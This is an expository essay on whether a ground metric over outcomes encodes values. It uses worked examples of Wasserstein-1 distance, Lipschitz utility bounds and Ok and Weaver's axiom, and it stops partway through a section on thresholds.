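# Whether a Ground Metric on Outcomes Already Encodes What an Agent Values

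## What is a ground metric on outcomes, and what is it for?

A ground metric gives a distance between any two outcomes an agent might care about. Its main use is to define a distance between probability distributions over outcomes, which measures how far apart two forecasts are, or how badly a crude model of the world departs from a detailed one. The construction comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies the most efficient way to move a pile of something from one arrangement to another. Combined with decision theory's account of what an agent values, it gives an inequality that limits how much an agent can lose by trusting a slightly wrong forecast. The inequality has no meaning without a ground metric, which raises the question of whether whoever supplies the metric has already taken a position on what matters.

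### Outcomes, utilities and distances

An outcome, or world-state, is a complete state or result that an agent can care about. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) with higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker can end up dry and unencumbered (utility 10), dry but carrying the umbrella (5), or wet (0). With a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so the walker should take it.

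The gaps between the utilities matter as well as their order. The same entry then changes the utilities to 8, 4 and 2. The outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it 4, so the advice changes from taking it to leaving it. Only multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, is sure to leave the advice unchanged.

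Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as Ok and Weaver (2021) restate it in *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions*, starts from an agent's ranking of lotteries. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and if mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes their order, then some utility function reproduces the ranking. The agent need not have the function's values in its head.

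A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and never makes the direct route longer than a detour through a third point. Straight-line distance between towns is a metric. A pseudometric can also put distinct points at distance zero, as difference in altitude does for two towns at the same height. A ground metric is a metric whose points are outcomes. For the walker, suppose somebody sets the two dry outcomes 1 apart and the wet outcome 2 from each. These distances are arbitrary, and a reader could reasonably dispute them.

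The Lipschitz constant of a utility function is the largest ratio of utility difference to ground distance over all pairs of outcomes, so it measures how steeply utility can change with distance. The calculations for the walker's two sets of utilities are as follows.

| Pair of outcomes | Ground distance | Utility gap (10, 5, 0) | Ratio | Utility gap (8, 4, 2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencumbered / with umbrella | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
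| With umbrella / wet | 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Unencumbered / wet | 2 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

So the constant is 5 for the first set and 4 for the second. A utility is Lipschitz if its constant is finite. This is always true with finitely many outcomes and a true metric, but it can fail with a pseudometric. For example, a distance that measures only how wet the walker gets puts the two dry outcomes at distance zero. A walker who minds carrying the umbrella still assigns them utilities that differ by 5, so no finite constant works.

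### Moving probability

Suppose two forecasts for a walk without the umbrella give rain probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55. Turning the first into the second means moving 0.05 of probability from "wet" to "dry and unencumbered". Those outcomes are 2 apart, so the probability moved times the distance is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. No other rearrangement gives a smaller total, so 0.1 is the Wasserstein-1 distance between the forecasts.

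With more outcomes there are many ways to shift the probability around. A transport plan m lists how much goes from each outcome x to each outcome y. The amounts leaving x must add up to what the first distribution, p, puts on x, and the amounts arriving at y must add up to what the second, q, puts on y. Writing d for the ground metric,

W₁(p, q) = the minimum, over all plans m, of Σ m(x, y) · d(x, y).

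If one forecast gives x probability 1 and the other gives y probability 1, only one transport plan exists, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between the forecasts is d(x, y). The Wasserstein-1 distance therefore extends the ground metric from outcomes to forecasts without changing it.

Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781, about how to move piles of dirt for construction. Galichon and Henry (2026) recount what followed in *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport*. Leonid Kantorovich independently rediscovered the problem in 1938 and gave it a probabilistic form, but he didn't connect it with Monge's until 1948. This work laid the foundations of linear programming and earned him a share of the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics. He also used transport to define a distance between probability distributions, so the name "Wasserstein distance" is a misattribution.

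### What a small distance guarantees

Suppose an agent relies on forecast q when the truth is p. Write u for the utility function, L for its Lipschitz constant, and U(p) for expected utility under p. Carry out the cheapest transport plan one parcel of probability at a time. Moving an amount m from x to y changes expected utility by m times the difference between u(y) and u(x), and that difference is at most L · d(x, y). Each parcel therefore changes expected utility by at most L times its own moving cost. Adding up the parcels gives the value-loss bound:

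|U(p) − U(q)| ≤ L · W₁(p, q).

For the walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0, the bound is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the actual change, from 4 to 4.5, is also 0.5. With utilities 8, 4 and 2, the bound is 0.4 and the actual change is 0.3.

It follows that if the forecast for every available act is within ε of the truth, an agent who picks the act that looks best loses at most 2Lε, because the forecast can overrate the chosen act by Lε and underrate the best one by as much. Suppose the walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.45 when it is really 0.6. Leaving the umbrella looks worth 5.5, more than the 5 from taking it, but is really worth 4, so the walker loses 1 unit of utility by leaving it. Here ε is 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 and the bound is 3, and bounds of this kind are often loose.

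Galichon and Henry give the parcel argument, in a more general form, as the easy half of Kantorovich's duality theorem. The version for metrics is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality:

W₁(p, q) = the largest value of |F(p) − F(q)| over all functions f with Lipschitz constant at most 1,

where F(p) is the average of f under p. In words, the least cost of moving probability equals the greatest gap that can open up between the two forecasts' averages of a single function, provided the function never climbs faster than the ground metric allows. Ok and Weaver state it for distributions with finite average spread on any separable metric space, meaning one in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily near every other point.

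Bartz and Reich (2014), in *Optimal Pricing for Optimal Transport*, explain the general theorem through prices. A distributor buys goods at x for one price and sells them at y for another. Producers and customers will use the distributor only if the markup is no more than the cost of carrying the goods themselves. Under that limit, the distributor's maximum profit equals the lowest total cost of transport. When the cost is a metric, one price list can serve for both buying and selling. Given any acceptable pair of lists, the distributor can set a new price at each place y equal to the lowest value, over all x, of the buying price at x plus the distance from x to y. The new price is never above the old buying price or below the old selling price, so the distributor does no worse. It also never differs between two places by more than the distance between them. A utility function with Lipschitz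 constant at most 1 is exactly such a price list.

The hard half of the duality rules out any better guarantee, because for any two forecasts, some utility with constant L has expected values that differ by L · W₁, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. The protected utilities are those whose expected values stay nearly the same when the distance between forecasts is small. Which utilities are protected depends on d.

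Halving every ground distance halves W₁ and doubles L, so the bound stays the same. Changing some distances relative to others can change the bound. Suppose the two dry outcomes stay 1 apart but the wet one moves to a distance of 10 from each. The first walker's Lipschitz constant is still 5, because the umbrella determines it, but the two forecasts are now 0.5 apart and the bound rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The guarantee is five times weaker, even though the weather, the forecasts and the walker's preferences have not changed.

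### Where the distance comes from

The simplest use of a ground metric is to compare predictions. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) points out that machine learning constantly handles probability distributions, such as datasets and generated samples, and that transport compares them by how mass should move from one to the other. A measure that only compares probabilities outcome by outcome puts forecasts certain of 19 and 20 degrees as far apart as forecasts certain of 20 and −5, because neither pair shares an outcome. With the difference in degrees as the ground metric, the transport distance is 1 for the first pair and 25 for the second.

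A ground metric can also be used to certify a simplified model. In approximate causal abstraction, a coarse causal model must predict the results of interventions to within a stated distance of a detailed model's predictions, and the value-loss bound turns that distance into a limit on lost utility. Designers of AI systems have also tried penalising an agent for how far it moves the world from some baseline, which again requires a distance between world-states.

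The term "ground distance" comes from computer vision. In *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) treated an image as a distribution of colours and wanted to find similar images in a large collection. They argued that comparing two distributions first requires a distance between their basic features, which they called the ground distance. One distribution is then treated as earth spread over the space and the other as a set of holes, and the distance between them is the least work needed to fill the holes. Their earlier paper, *The Earth Mover's Distance, Multi-Dimensional Scaling, and Color-Based Image Retrieval*, credits the name "earth mover's distance" to Stolfi, who was thinking of road-design programs that work out how to move earth from cuttings to embankments.

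For colour, Rubner and colleagues used a space that psychophysicists had built from people's comparisons of pairs of colours, in which short distances roughly match perceived differences. Ordinary red-green-blue coordinates did clearly worse. The group still used different ground distances in different experiments. In their first colour experiment they used one that levels off, so that a few very different colours could not dominate the comparison. For searching 20,000 photographs they went back to plain Euclidean distance in the perceptual space, partly because it found more of the relevant images. They wrote that the ground distance "can be any distance and will be chosen according to the problem ...".

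Cuturi and Avis (2011) took up that remark in *Ground Metric Learning*. They note that the ground metric is the only parameter of a transport distance, and argue that no single metric could suit every learning problem, even for the same features. They propose learning the metric from pairs of distributions that someone has marked as similar or dissimilar. An algorithm searches for the ground metric that brings the similar pairs together and pushes the dissimilar ones apart. This moves the choice of metric to whoever marks the pairs.

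Comparing distributions without an explicit ground metric still involves an implicit one. Rubner and colleagues observe that measures which compare distributions category by category use an extreme ground distance, treating two things in the same category as identical and two things in different categories as too far apart to count as similar at all. Cuturi and Avis show that half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions is exactly a transport distance whose ground metric sets every pair of distinct features 1 apart. For the walker, that metric would make carrying an umbrella in the sun and getting soaked equally far from an unencumbered stroll.

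The bound needs a metric, and whoever chooses it may be committing to very little about value. On a finite set of outcomes, every utility is Lipschitz under every metric, so one could regard the metric as a technical convenience that changes the Lipschitz constants without ruling out any preferences.

Alternatively, the metric may be a partial statement of values. Anyone who places two outcomes close together and relies on the bound is assuming that the utilities they hope to protect differ little between those outcomes. This assumption excludes some utilities but doesn't single one out. It can't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, because a utility and its negative have the same Lipschitz constant.

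A bolder view is that choosing the metric is the same problem as working out what is valuable. On this view, you have to know what matters before you can tell which differences between outcomes are large and which are negligible, and someone who had every distance right might have little left to learn except which direction is better.

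## What does choosing a metric commit one to about values?

Choosing a metric on outcomes and a unit for utility limits how much any two outcomes can differ in utility. It doesn't determine which outcome is better, or whether the difference between them matters at all. The short proof also shows what one would have to add to a metric to fully specify what an agent values.

### A metric as a list of ceilings

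Call a utility function 1-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The utilities of any two outcomes then differ by no more than the distance between them. Every metric d picks out a set of 1-Lipschitz utilities, and anyone who has the set can recover the metric from it, because

d(x, y) = the largest value of |u(x) − u(y)| over all 1-Lipschitz utilities u.

By definition, no 1-Lipschitz utility can differ between x and y by more than d(x, y), and the utility u(z) = d(x, z) differs by exactly that much, since u(x) = 0 and u(y) = d(x, y). To see that u is 1-Lipschitz, take any outcomes z and w. The triangle inequality gives d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w), so u(w) − u(z) is at most d(z, w), and swapping z and w gives the same limit on u(z) − u(w). Avery (2014), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, derives the same fact from a general theorem of category theory,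 the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. In that form, the result is that every metric space sits inside the space of its 1-Lipschitz functions with all distances preserved.

The walker's two dry outcomes, unencumbered and carrying an umbrella, are 1 apart, and the wet outcome is 2 from each. Using distance from the wet outcome as the utility function gives the unencumbered, umbrella and wet outcomes utilities of 2, 2 and 0, which fits someone who minds only getting wet. Using distance from the unencumbered outcome gives 0, 1 and 2, which fits someone who most wants to get wet. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, and for every pair of outcomes at least one of them gives the largest utility difference the metric allows.

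The triangle inequality adds no further assumption about value. Suppose someone limits the difference in utility to at most 1 between being dry and unencumbered and being dry with an umbrella, at most 1 between carrying the umbrella and getting wet, and at most 5 between being unencumbered and getting wet. The limit of 5 has no effect, because the other two already keep that difference to at most 2. If we replace each limit with the smallest total along any chain of outcomes connecting the pair, the new limits allow exactly the same utilities and satisfy the triangle inequality. Avery gives the general formula for this "least-cost" distance. So any table of limits on utility differences, however arbitrary, is equivalent to a pseudometric, provided that distances can be infinite where the table sets no limit.

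The ceilings constrain an agent more once a few of its utilities are known. Suppose the walker assigns 2 to the unencumbered outcome and 0 to the wet one. The utility of carrying the umbrella must be within 1 of the first and within 2 of the second, so it is between 1 and 2. The general rule, also in Avery, is that the utility of an outcome y can be at most the lowest value of u(x) + d(x, y) over all outcomes x with known utility, and at least the highest value of u(x) − d(x, y). If the same walker's feelings weaken until the known utilities are 0.2 and 0, the umbrella's utility could be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2, so it could be the best outcome or the worst. Most of what one can learn about an agent from a metric depends on some of the agent's utility differences being close to their ceilings.

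### Sign and scale

If u is 1-Lipschitz, so is u multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. A distance of 3 between two outcomes therefore allows any utility difference from −3 to 3. The same metric is compatible with preferring either outcome or being indifferent between them.

Distances between forecasts generally do not distinguish an agent who would welcome a change from one who would dread it equally. Given a class of functions, the integral probability metric between two forecasts is the largest absolute difference between their averages of any one function in the class. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) requires the class to contain −f whenever it contains f, as the class of 1-Lipschitz functions behind the Wasserstein-1 distance does. The definition then no longer needs absolute value signs, as *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020)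 notes, because if the average of f falls from the first forecast to the second, the average of −f rises by the same amount. If f represents one agent's values and −f the other's, both agents contribute the same number to the distance.

With finitely many outcomes, any metric keeps distinct outcomes some minimum distance apart, so every utility function is Lipschitz. The condition therefore rules out no agent unless the constant is specified. The value-loss bound still holds under a badly chosen metric, but if the metric puts two outcomes close together that the agent values very differently, the bound becomes too loose to be useful for other pairs. Suppose the wet outcome is 0.001 from the unencumbered one and both are 1 from the umbrella. For the walker with utilities of 10 for "unencumbered", 5 for "umbrella" and 0 for "wet", the Lipschitz constant is then 10,000. Shifting 0.05 of probability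 from "unencumbered" to "wet" moves the distribution a distance of 0.00005, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the true loss. Shifting the same 0.05 from "unencumbered" to "umbrella" moves it a distance of 0.05, so the bound is 500, while the true loss is 0.25.

The utilities of x and y can differ by at most L · d(x, y), measured in the agent's own units. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number divides L by that number and leaves this limit unchanged, so only the ratios between distances matter. Utility has no natural unit either, so Ok and Weaver can take a family of utilities and rescale each nonconstant one to have Lipschitz constant 1. They point out that the rescaled family represents the same preferences.

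A metric with no unit therefore rules out no preferences over finitely many outcomes, because any agent's utilities can be scaled down until they fit under the ceilings. To restrict preferences, someone has to specify the utility gap between one pair of outcomes and claim that no other pair has a larger gap relative to its distance. If the gap between the two dry outcomes is 5 and no pair is steeper, then the gap between "unencumbered" and "wet" is at most 10 under the original distances, and at most 50 if the wet outcome lies 10 away. The claim about steepness is about what the agent values, and the metric alone doesn't contain it.

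### Building a metric from utilities

The correspondence also runs the other way. Any utility u is 1-Lipschitz under the pseudometric

d(x, y) = |u(x) − u(y)|,

which puts two outcomes at distance zero when the agent is indifferent between them. For the walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0 the distances are 5, 5 and 10. Such a metric holds nearly everything there is to know about u. The distances can only come from three points on a line, with the umbrella halfway between the other two, and a line can be read in just two directions. So anyone who knows that the metric came from a single utility can reconstruct that utility, except for an added constant and the sign.

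Even this metric protects preferences that have little in common with the walker's. For example, "distance from umbrella" gives the three outcomes 5, 0 and 5, which matches the preferences of somebody who hates carrying an umbrella and doesn't care about rain.

With several utilities to protect, take the largest gap that any of them shows:

d(x, y) = the largest of |u₁(x) − u₁(y)|, |u₂(x) − u₂(y)|, and so on.

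The smallest pseudometric under which every utility function on a list is 1-Lipschitz sets the distance between two outcomes to the largest utility gap that any function on the list gives them. The distances in the walker's example, which looked arbitrary, can arise in this way. Suppose one person minds only getting wet and assigns utilities 2, 2 and 0 to "unencumbered", "umbrella" and "wet", while another minds only carrying things and assigns 1, 0 and 1. The first person's gaps are 0 between the dry outcomes and 2 between either of them and "wet". The second person's are 1 between the dry outcomes, 1 between "umbrella" and "wet", and 0 between "unencumbered" and "wet". Taking the larger gap for each pair gives a distance of 1 between the dry outcomes and 2 between either of them and "wet". Two walkers who were not on the list also have 1-Lipschitz utilities under this metric. One minds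 both nuisances in full, with utilities 3, 2 and 1, and the other has the opposite preferences and wants to be as wet and as burdened as possible.

These extra utilities can put two forecasts far apart even when none of the agents used to define the metric has a reason to care which is true. Suppose Ana and Ben are going out for an evening, and both the food and the music may be good or bad. Ana gives 1 to good food and 0 to bad food, and ignores the music. Ben gives 1 to good music and 0 to bad music, and ignores the food. Any two of the four possible evenings differ in the food or the music, so the larger of Ana's and Ben's utility gaps is always 1, and the metric puts all distinct evenings at distance 1. In one forecast, a coin decides between an evening with everything good and one with everything bad. In the other, it decides between good food with bad music and bad food with good music.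 Ana has an even chance of good food under both forecasts, and Ben has an even chance of good music, so neither has any reason to care which forecast is true. Yet the forecasts share no outcome, so all the probability has to move a distance of 1, and the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 1, the maximum possible.

The utility responsible belongs to somebody who wants the food and the music to match, good with good or bad with bad. The metric protects this taste even though nobody in the example has it, because a set of 1-Lipschitz utilities is closed under four operations: adding a constant, reversing the sign, averaging two members, and giving each outcome the higher or the lower of the values that two members assign to it. The matching taste can be built from Ana's and Ben's utilities. The lower of the two is 1 only when everything is good. After reversing both signs and adding 1, the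 lower of the results is 1 only when everything is bad. Taking the higher of these two functions at each outcome gives the taste for matching. On a finite set of outcomes, repeating these operations generates every 1-Lipschitz utility and nothing else.

Someone who wants to protect only Ana and Ben can skip the ground metric and define the distance between two forecasts as the larger of the two changes in expected utility. This is an integral probability metric with a very small class of functions, and it puts the two forecasts at distance zero. It also protects people with a few other tastes, such as any average of Ana's and Ben's. *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) calls the largest class of functions that produces a given distance the maximal generator, and *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition*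 (2023) restates the result that each class has exactly one. For the evening's ground metric, the maximal generator contains every function whose highest and lowest values are at most 1 apart.

A ground metric records the stakes for each pair of outcomes separately, so it can't record that nobody cares about a certain combination of pairs. But it is much simpler to write down, and it covers people whose tastes combine the listed ones in ways nobody thought to ask about. Whether these advantages justify the lost information depends on how complete the list of utilities was. The metric is the worse choice for Ana and Ben, but it could be the better one for a planner who has interviewed a dozen people out of a million.

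### How a Lipschitz preference shows up in choices

Nobody can observe a utility function, so Ok and Weaver look for a condition on an agent's choices between lotteries that holds exactly when the agent's utility is Lipschitz. An earlier condition, from the mathematician Levin, refers to the utility functions themselves. Ok and Weaver show that the two conditions agree for every ranking that satisfies independence, the requirement that mixing the same third lottery into two others never changes their order.

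Suppose an agent prefers lottery p to lottery q. Somebody tries to overturn this by mixing something unattractive, p′, into p and something attractive, q′, into q, each with weight λ. The agent now faces p with probability 1 − λ and p′ with probability λ on one side, and q with probability 1 − λ and q′ with probability λ on the other. A preference is Lipschitz in Ok and Weaver's sense if for each such p and q there is a number K greater than 0 such that the agent never comes to rank the q side at least as high, whatever p′ and q′ may be, as long as

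λ < K / (K + W₁(p′, q′)).

With K = 2 and W₁(p′, q′) = 6, the threshold is a weight of 2/8, or 1/4. For example, consider an agent who values every dollar equally, with distance measured in dollars. If p is 2 dollars for sure and q is nothing, we can mix p with nothing and q with a prize of 6 dollars. When the added outcomes have a weight of 1/4, both mixtures have an expected value of 1.50 dollars. At any smaller weight, the mixture containing p has the higher expected value.

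The same arithmetic works for any Lipschitz utility. After rescaling the utility so that its Lipschitz constant is 1, let K be the expected utility of p minus that of q, which measures how strongly the agent prefers p to q in units of distance. Mixing reduces this difference to (1 − λ)K, and q′ can be better than p′ by at most W₁(p′, q′). The agent therefore still prefers the mixture containing p if λ · W₁(p′, q′) is less than (1 − λ)K, which means λ is below K/(K + W₁(p′, q′)). For the walker with utilities 10, 5 and 0, the rescaled values are 2, 1 and 0. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 1 and leaving it has 0.8, so K is 0.2. No two lotteries over these outcomes are more than 2 apart, so mixing in other lotteries with a weight below 0.2/2.2, or 1/11, cannot reverse the walker's decision.

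Ok and Weaver's main theorem is the converse. A ranking of lotteries satisfies independence and their axiom if and only if some family of Lipschitz utilities represents it, meaning that p ranks at least as high as q exactly when every utility in the family gives p at least as high an expected value. If the agent can compare any two lotteries, a single utility is enough. To prove this, they take the set of all positive multiples of differences p − q for which the agent ranks p at least as high as q. Independence makes this set a convex cone, and their axiom makes it closed. If the agent does not rank p at least as high as q, a hyperplane therefore separates p − q from the cone. When W₁ measures the size of differences between lotteries, every continuous linear function on them is the expected value of some Lipschitz function, so each such hyperplane corresponds to a Lipschitz utility.

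The argument for the axiom starts with even odds. Let K be the distance between p′ and q′ below which a half chance of getting q′ in place of p′ cannot make up for a half chance of getting q in place of p. Ok and Weaver then assume that this distance scales with the odds, so that if p′ and q′ are less than a times K apart, odds of a to 1 against q′ are not enough to compensate. In the worked example a is 3, which gives q′ a weight of 1/4.

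For prizes further apart than K, independence already implies this scaling. In the 6-dollar example, mixing both p′ and q′ with the same third lottery, given a weight of 2/3, reduces the distance between them from 6 to 2. It reduces what is at stake by the same factor, so the verdict at even odds carries over. The axiom adds to independence only at short distances, because mixing can shrink a difference but not enlarge it. There the axiom requires the stakes to shrink at least in proportion to the distance.

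An agent whose utility is the square root of a sum of money breaks this rule. Let p be 1 dollar and q be nothing, so their utilities differ by 1 and the critical distance at even odds is 1 dollar. Mix 1 cent into q and nothing into p. These additions are 0.01 dollars apart, so with K = 1 the preference for p should survive any weight on them up to about 0.99. But at a weight of 0.95, p's remaining lead in utility is 0.05, while the cent adds 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 to the other side, so the agent switches. A smaller K only moves the failure to smaller sums, and if money divides without limit, no K above zero works.

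In practice the axiom forbids very little. It holds for every expected-utility maximiser with finitely many prizes, and Ok and Weaver acknowledge that nobody could test a continuity axiom in real life. They also prove that it holds for virtually every stochastic order, a type of ranking that places one lottery above another only in clear cases. The standard example ranks one money lottery above another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of exceeding that amount. The utilities that represent this order include arbitrarily steep ramps. The theorem allows them because each utility's steepness needs a finite limit, but the limit can differ from one utility to another.

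Ok and Weaver justify the axiom informally by saying that d(x, y) measures how similar two prizes are and that W₁ extends this measure to lotteries. If p′ and q′ are similar enough, swapping one for the other shouldn't compensate for much. This assumes that similar prizes matter similarly to the agent. If "similar" means that two prizes look alike or differ in few particulars, then a wedding ring and a perfect copy are about as similar as prizes can be, yet the owner may care a great deal which one the jeweller returns. A single pair like that only forces K to be small, but an infinite sequence of ever closer pairs would violate the axiom if the stakes did not shrink. If "similar" instead means alike in the respects that the agent cares about, the axiom is close to automatic, because measuring the distances already requires knowing the agent's preferences.

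The theorem does not depend on either reading. It holds on any separable metric space, including one with randomly drawn distances, and it translates a fact about utilities into a fact about choices. The value judgement comes in when someone picks a particular d and expects real people to satisfy the axiom with a K large enough to be useful.

### How direction gets in

Dropping the requirement that distance be the same both ways gives a quasimetric. Lawvere (1973), in *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, the article that Avery's piece expounds, treats such distances as the natural case, and in a later commentary on it he argues that mathematicians fixed the usual definition of a metric too hastily. Avery suggests thinking of the distance from x to y as the least time or effort it takes to get from one to the other, which differs between walking up a hill and walking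 down. A utility is 1-Lipschitz under a quasimetric if

u(y) − u(x) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

With an asymmetric metric, the distance from x to y limits how much better y can be than x, and the distance from y to x limits how much worse it can be. If the distance from "unencumbered" to "wet" is 0 and the distance from "wet" to "unencumbered" is 2, then "wet" can't be better than "unencumbered" but can be worse by up to 2. Reversing the sign of a utility function that the metric allows generally produces one that it doesn't allow.

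At one extreme, a quasimetric encodes only a ranking. If d(x, y) is 0 when y ranks no higher than x and infinity otherwise, the 1-Lipschitz utilities are exactly those that respect the ranking. At the other extreme, a quasimetric encodes a whole utility function u, up to an added constant. If d(x, y) is u(y) − u(x) where that is positive and 0 otherwise, then d(x, y) − d(y, x) = u(y) − u(x). Lawvere describes two ways to make a quasimetric symmetric, adding the two distances or taking the larger one, and advises waiting until the end of a calculation to do so because the asymmetry "carries considerable information". In the example of the wet walker, either method gives a distance of 2 both ways, so a 1-Lipschitz utility can then prefer getting wet.

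A quasimetric based on effort can get the direction of value wrong. It seems to work for a cup, which is easy to smash and hard to mend. Under such a quasimetric, an intact cup can be much better than a broken one, while a broken cup can be only slightly better than an intact one. But if a pill cures a fatal illness with almost no effort, the distance from "ill" to "cured" is tiny, so under every 1-Lipschitz utility the cure is barely an improvement. Such a limit makes sense for the prices of Bartz and Reich's distributor, whose customers can always fetch the goods themselves. Nothing similar limits how much an easy change can improve things, so anyone who wants a quasimetric to reflect the direction of value has to build that direction into it.

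Direction can also enter while the metric stays symmetric, if somebody names a goal g and adds the rule that closer is better:

u(x) = −d(x, g).

Designers of AI agents sometimes train them on a reward equal to the negative of the distance from a goal g. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and the utility difference between the goal and any other outcome reaches the ceiling, the largest difference the metric allows. If the walker's goal is to be dry and unencumbered, the utilities are 0 for the goal, −1 for carrying the umbrella and −2 for getting wet. With a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −1.2 and taking it has −1, so the walker should take it. If the wet outcome is instead at a distance of 1.5, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.9, so the walker should leave it. The advice changes when the wet outcome is 5/3 as far from the goal as carrying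 the umbrella is. Ratios of distances, which earlier only compared ceilings, now determine what the walker should do.

Once the goal g and the rule are fixed, the distances from g determine the agent's utility function. The other distances don't affect its decisions, so the distance between "umbrella" and "wet" could be anything from 1 to 3. The rule requires g to be the best outcome but does not otherwise restrict the agent's preferences. For any utility function u with g as its unique maximum, we can set d(x, g) = u(g) − u(x) and define the distance between any two other outcomes as the sum of their distances from g. The result is a metric for which the rule returns u.

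Preferring outcomes closer to the goal is still a separate commitment from accepting the goal and the metric. A walker might assign utility 0 to the unencumbered outcome, −1 to carrying an umbrella and −0.5 to getting wet. The walker regards the unencumbered outcome as best, and these utilities are 1-Lipschitz under the original distances. But the walker would rather get wet than carry an umbrella, even though the wet outcome is further from the goal.

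Political philosophers have debated a similar gap between having an ideal and being able to rank what falls short of it. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) objects that theories of a perfectly just society, above all John Rawls's, don't tell anyone how to compare two imperfect societies, such as the United States as it then was, with more than 40 million people lacking medical insurance, and the same country with that one problem solved. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, rejects most of Sen's criticism of Rawls but states this part of it in terms of distance, saying that comparing arrangements requires both the ideal and a metric for how far each arrangement is from it.

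Sen goes further and doubts that comparing two societies requires an ideal at all. In his example, deciding between a Picasso and a Dalí doesn't require identifying the perfect picture. This counts against using distance to a goal to find out which of two outcomes is better, since that method makes the comparison depend on a third outcome. The resulting ranking may still be right, because any ranking with a best outcome can be expressed as distances from that outcome. But the goal contributes little to the ranking, since two reformers who share an ideal but disagree about distances can put all the imperfect societies in opposite orders.

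## How can one utility be smooth in one space and jump in another?

The same preferences can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 under one metric and 1000 under another, or no finite constant at all.

### Three kitchens

Kitchen A is safe. Kitchen B is the same room with the gas on and unlit. Kitchen C is the same room, safe but rearranged. The owner assigns utilities of 0 to A, −100 to B and −1 to C, where the rearrangement is a mild nuisance. A physical distance roughly measures how far things have moved. It puts A and B 0.1 apart, because one knob has turned, and C 10 from both. A hazard distance puts A and B 100 apart, A and C 1 apart, and B and C 99 apart.

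| Pair | Utility gap | Physical distance | Ratio | Hazard distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A / B | 100 | 0.1 | 1000 | 100 | 1 |
| A / C | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B / C | 99 | 10 | 9.9 | 99 | 1 |

The owner's Lipschitz constant is 1000 under the physical distance and 1 under the hazard distance.

Suppose a model predicts that a cleaning robot will leave behind kitchen A, but there is a 0.05 chance that it will leave behind kitchen B. The Wasserstein-1 distance between forecast and truth is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 under the physical metric and 0.05 × 100 = 5 under the hazard metric. The true expected utility is 5 below the forecast. The value-loss bound, which multiplies the distance by the Lipschitz constant, is exactly 5 under both metrics, so the guarantee still holds with the physical metric. But an error of 0.005 looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know that the Lipschitz constant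 under the physical metric is 1000. Someone who had only compared A with C would estimate the constant at 0.1 and expect a loss of at most 0.0005, which is 10,000 times too small.

Now suppose a different model predicts A when the truth is certainly C. The physical error is 10, the hazard error is 1, and the true loss is 1. With the constant of 1000 that the gas requires, the physical bound is 10,000, while the hazard bound is 1. A constant large enough to cover the gas therefore makes the physical bound useless for the furniture. The model that misses the gas has a physical error 2000 times smaller than this one, so a developer who chose by physical error would pick it and lose five times as much utility.

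One could keep the physical metric and give each pair of kitchens its own constant of 1000, 0.1 or 9.9. Multiplying each physical distance by its constant gives 100, 1 and 99, which are both the hazard distances and the owner's utility gaps. The bound is tight for all three pairs because the constants already include how much the owner cares about each difference.

The hazard metric can fail for other people. Suppose a blind cook who finds everything by touch assigns 0 to A, −100 to B and −10 to C. The cook's constant under the hazard metric is 10, so the bound for the model that misses the gas rises to 50, while the true loss is 5. Using the larger of the physical and hazard distances for each pair (100, 10 and 99) brings the constant back to 1 for both the cook and the owner. The owner's bound for the moved furniture is then 10, which is loose but usable. This works only because the physical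 distance of 10 happens to equal the difference between the cook's utilities for A and C. If physical distance were measured in units a hundred times smaller, the same move would have a distance of 1000, and the owner's bound would also be 1000.

### Thresholds

When outcomes vary continuously, a utility may have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a dam overflows when the water reaches 10 m, causing a loss of 1000, and nothing else matters. The loss is 0 at 9.999 m and 1000 at 10 m, a ratio of one million per metre. Starting from 9.999999 m, the ratio is one billion per metre. No finite constant covers every pair of water levels, and a forecast can be arbitrarily close to the true level and still be wrong about the loss by the full 1000.

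Adding noise restores a finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose the actual level differs from the nominal level by a random amount, spread evenly between −0.05 m and 0.05 m. The expected loss is then zero up to a nominal level of 9.95 m and rises linearly to 1000 at 10.05 m, so the Lipschitz constant is 10,000 per metre. At 9.98 m, for example, the chance of overflow is 0.3 and the expected loss is 300. If the forecast is 9.97 m and the truth is 9.98 m, the bound on the difference in expected loss is 100, which is exactly the difference between 200 and 300.

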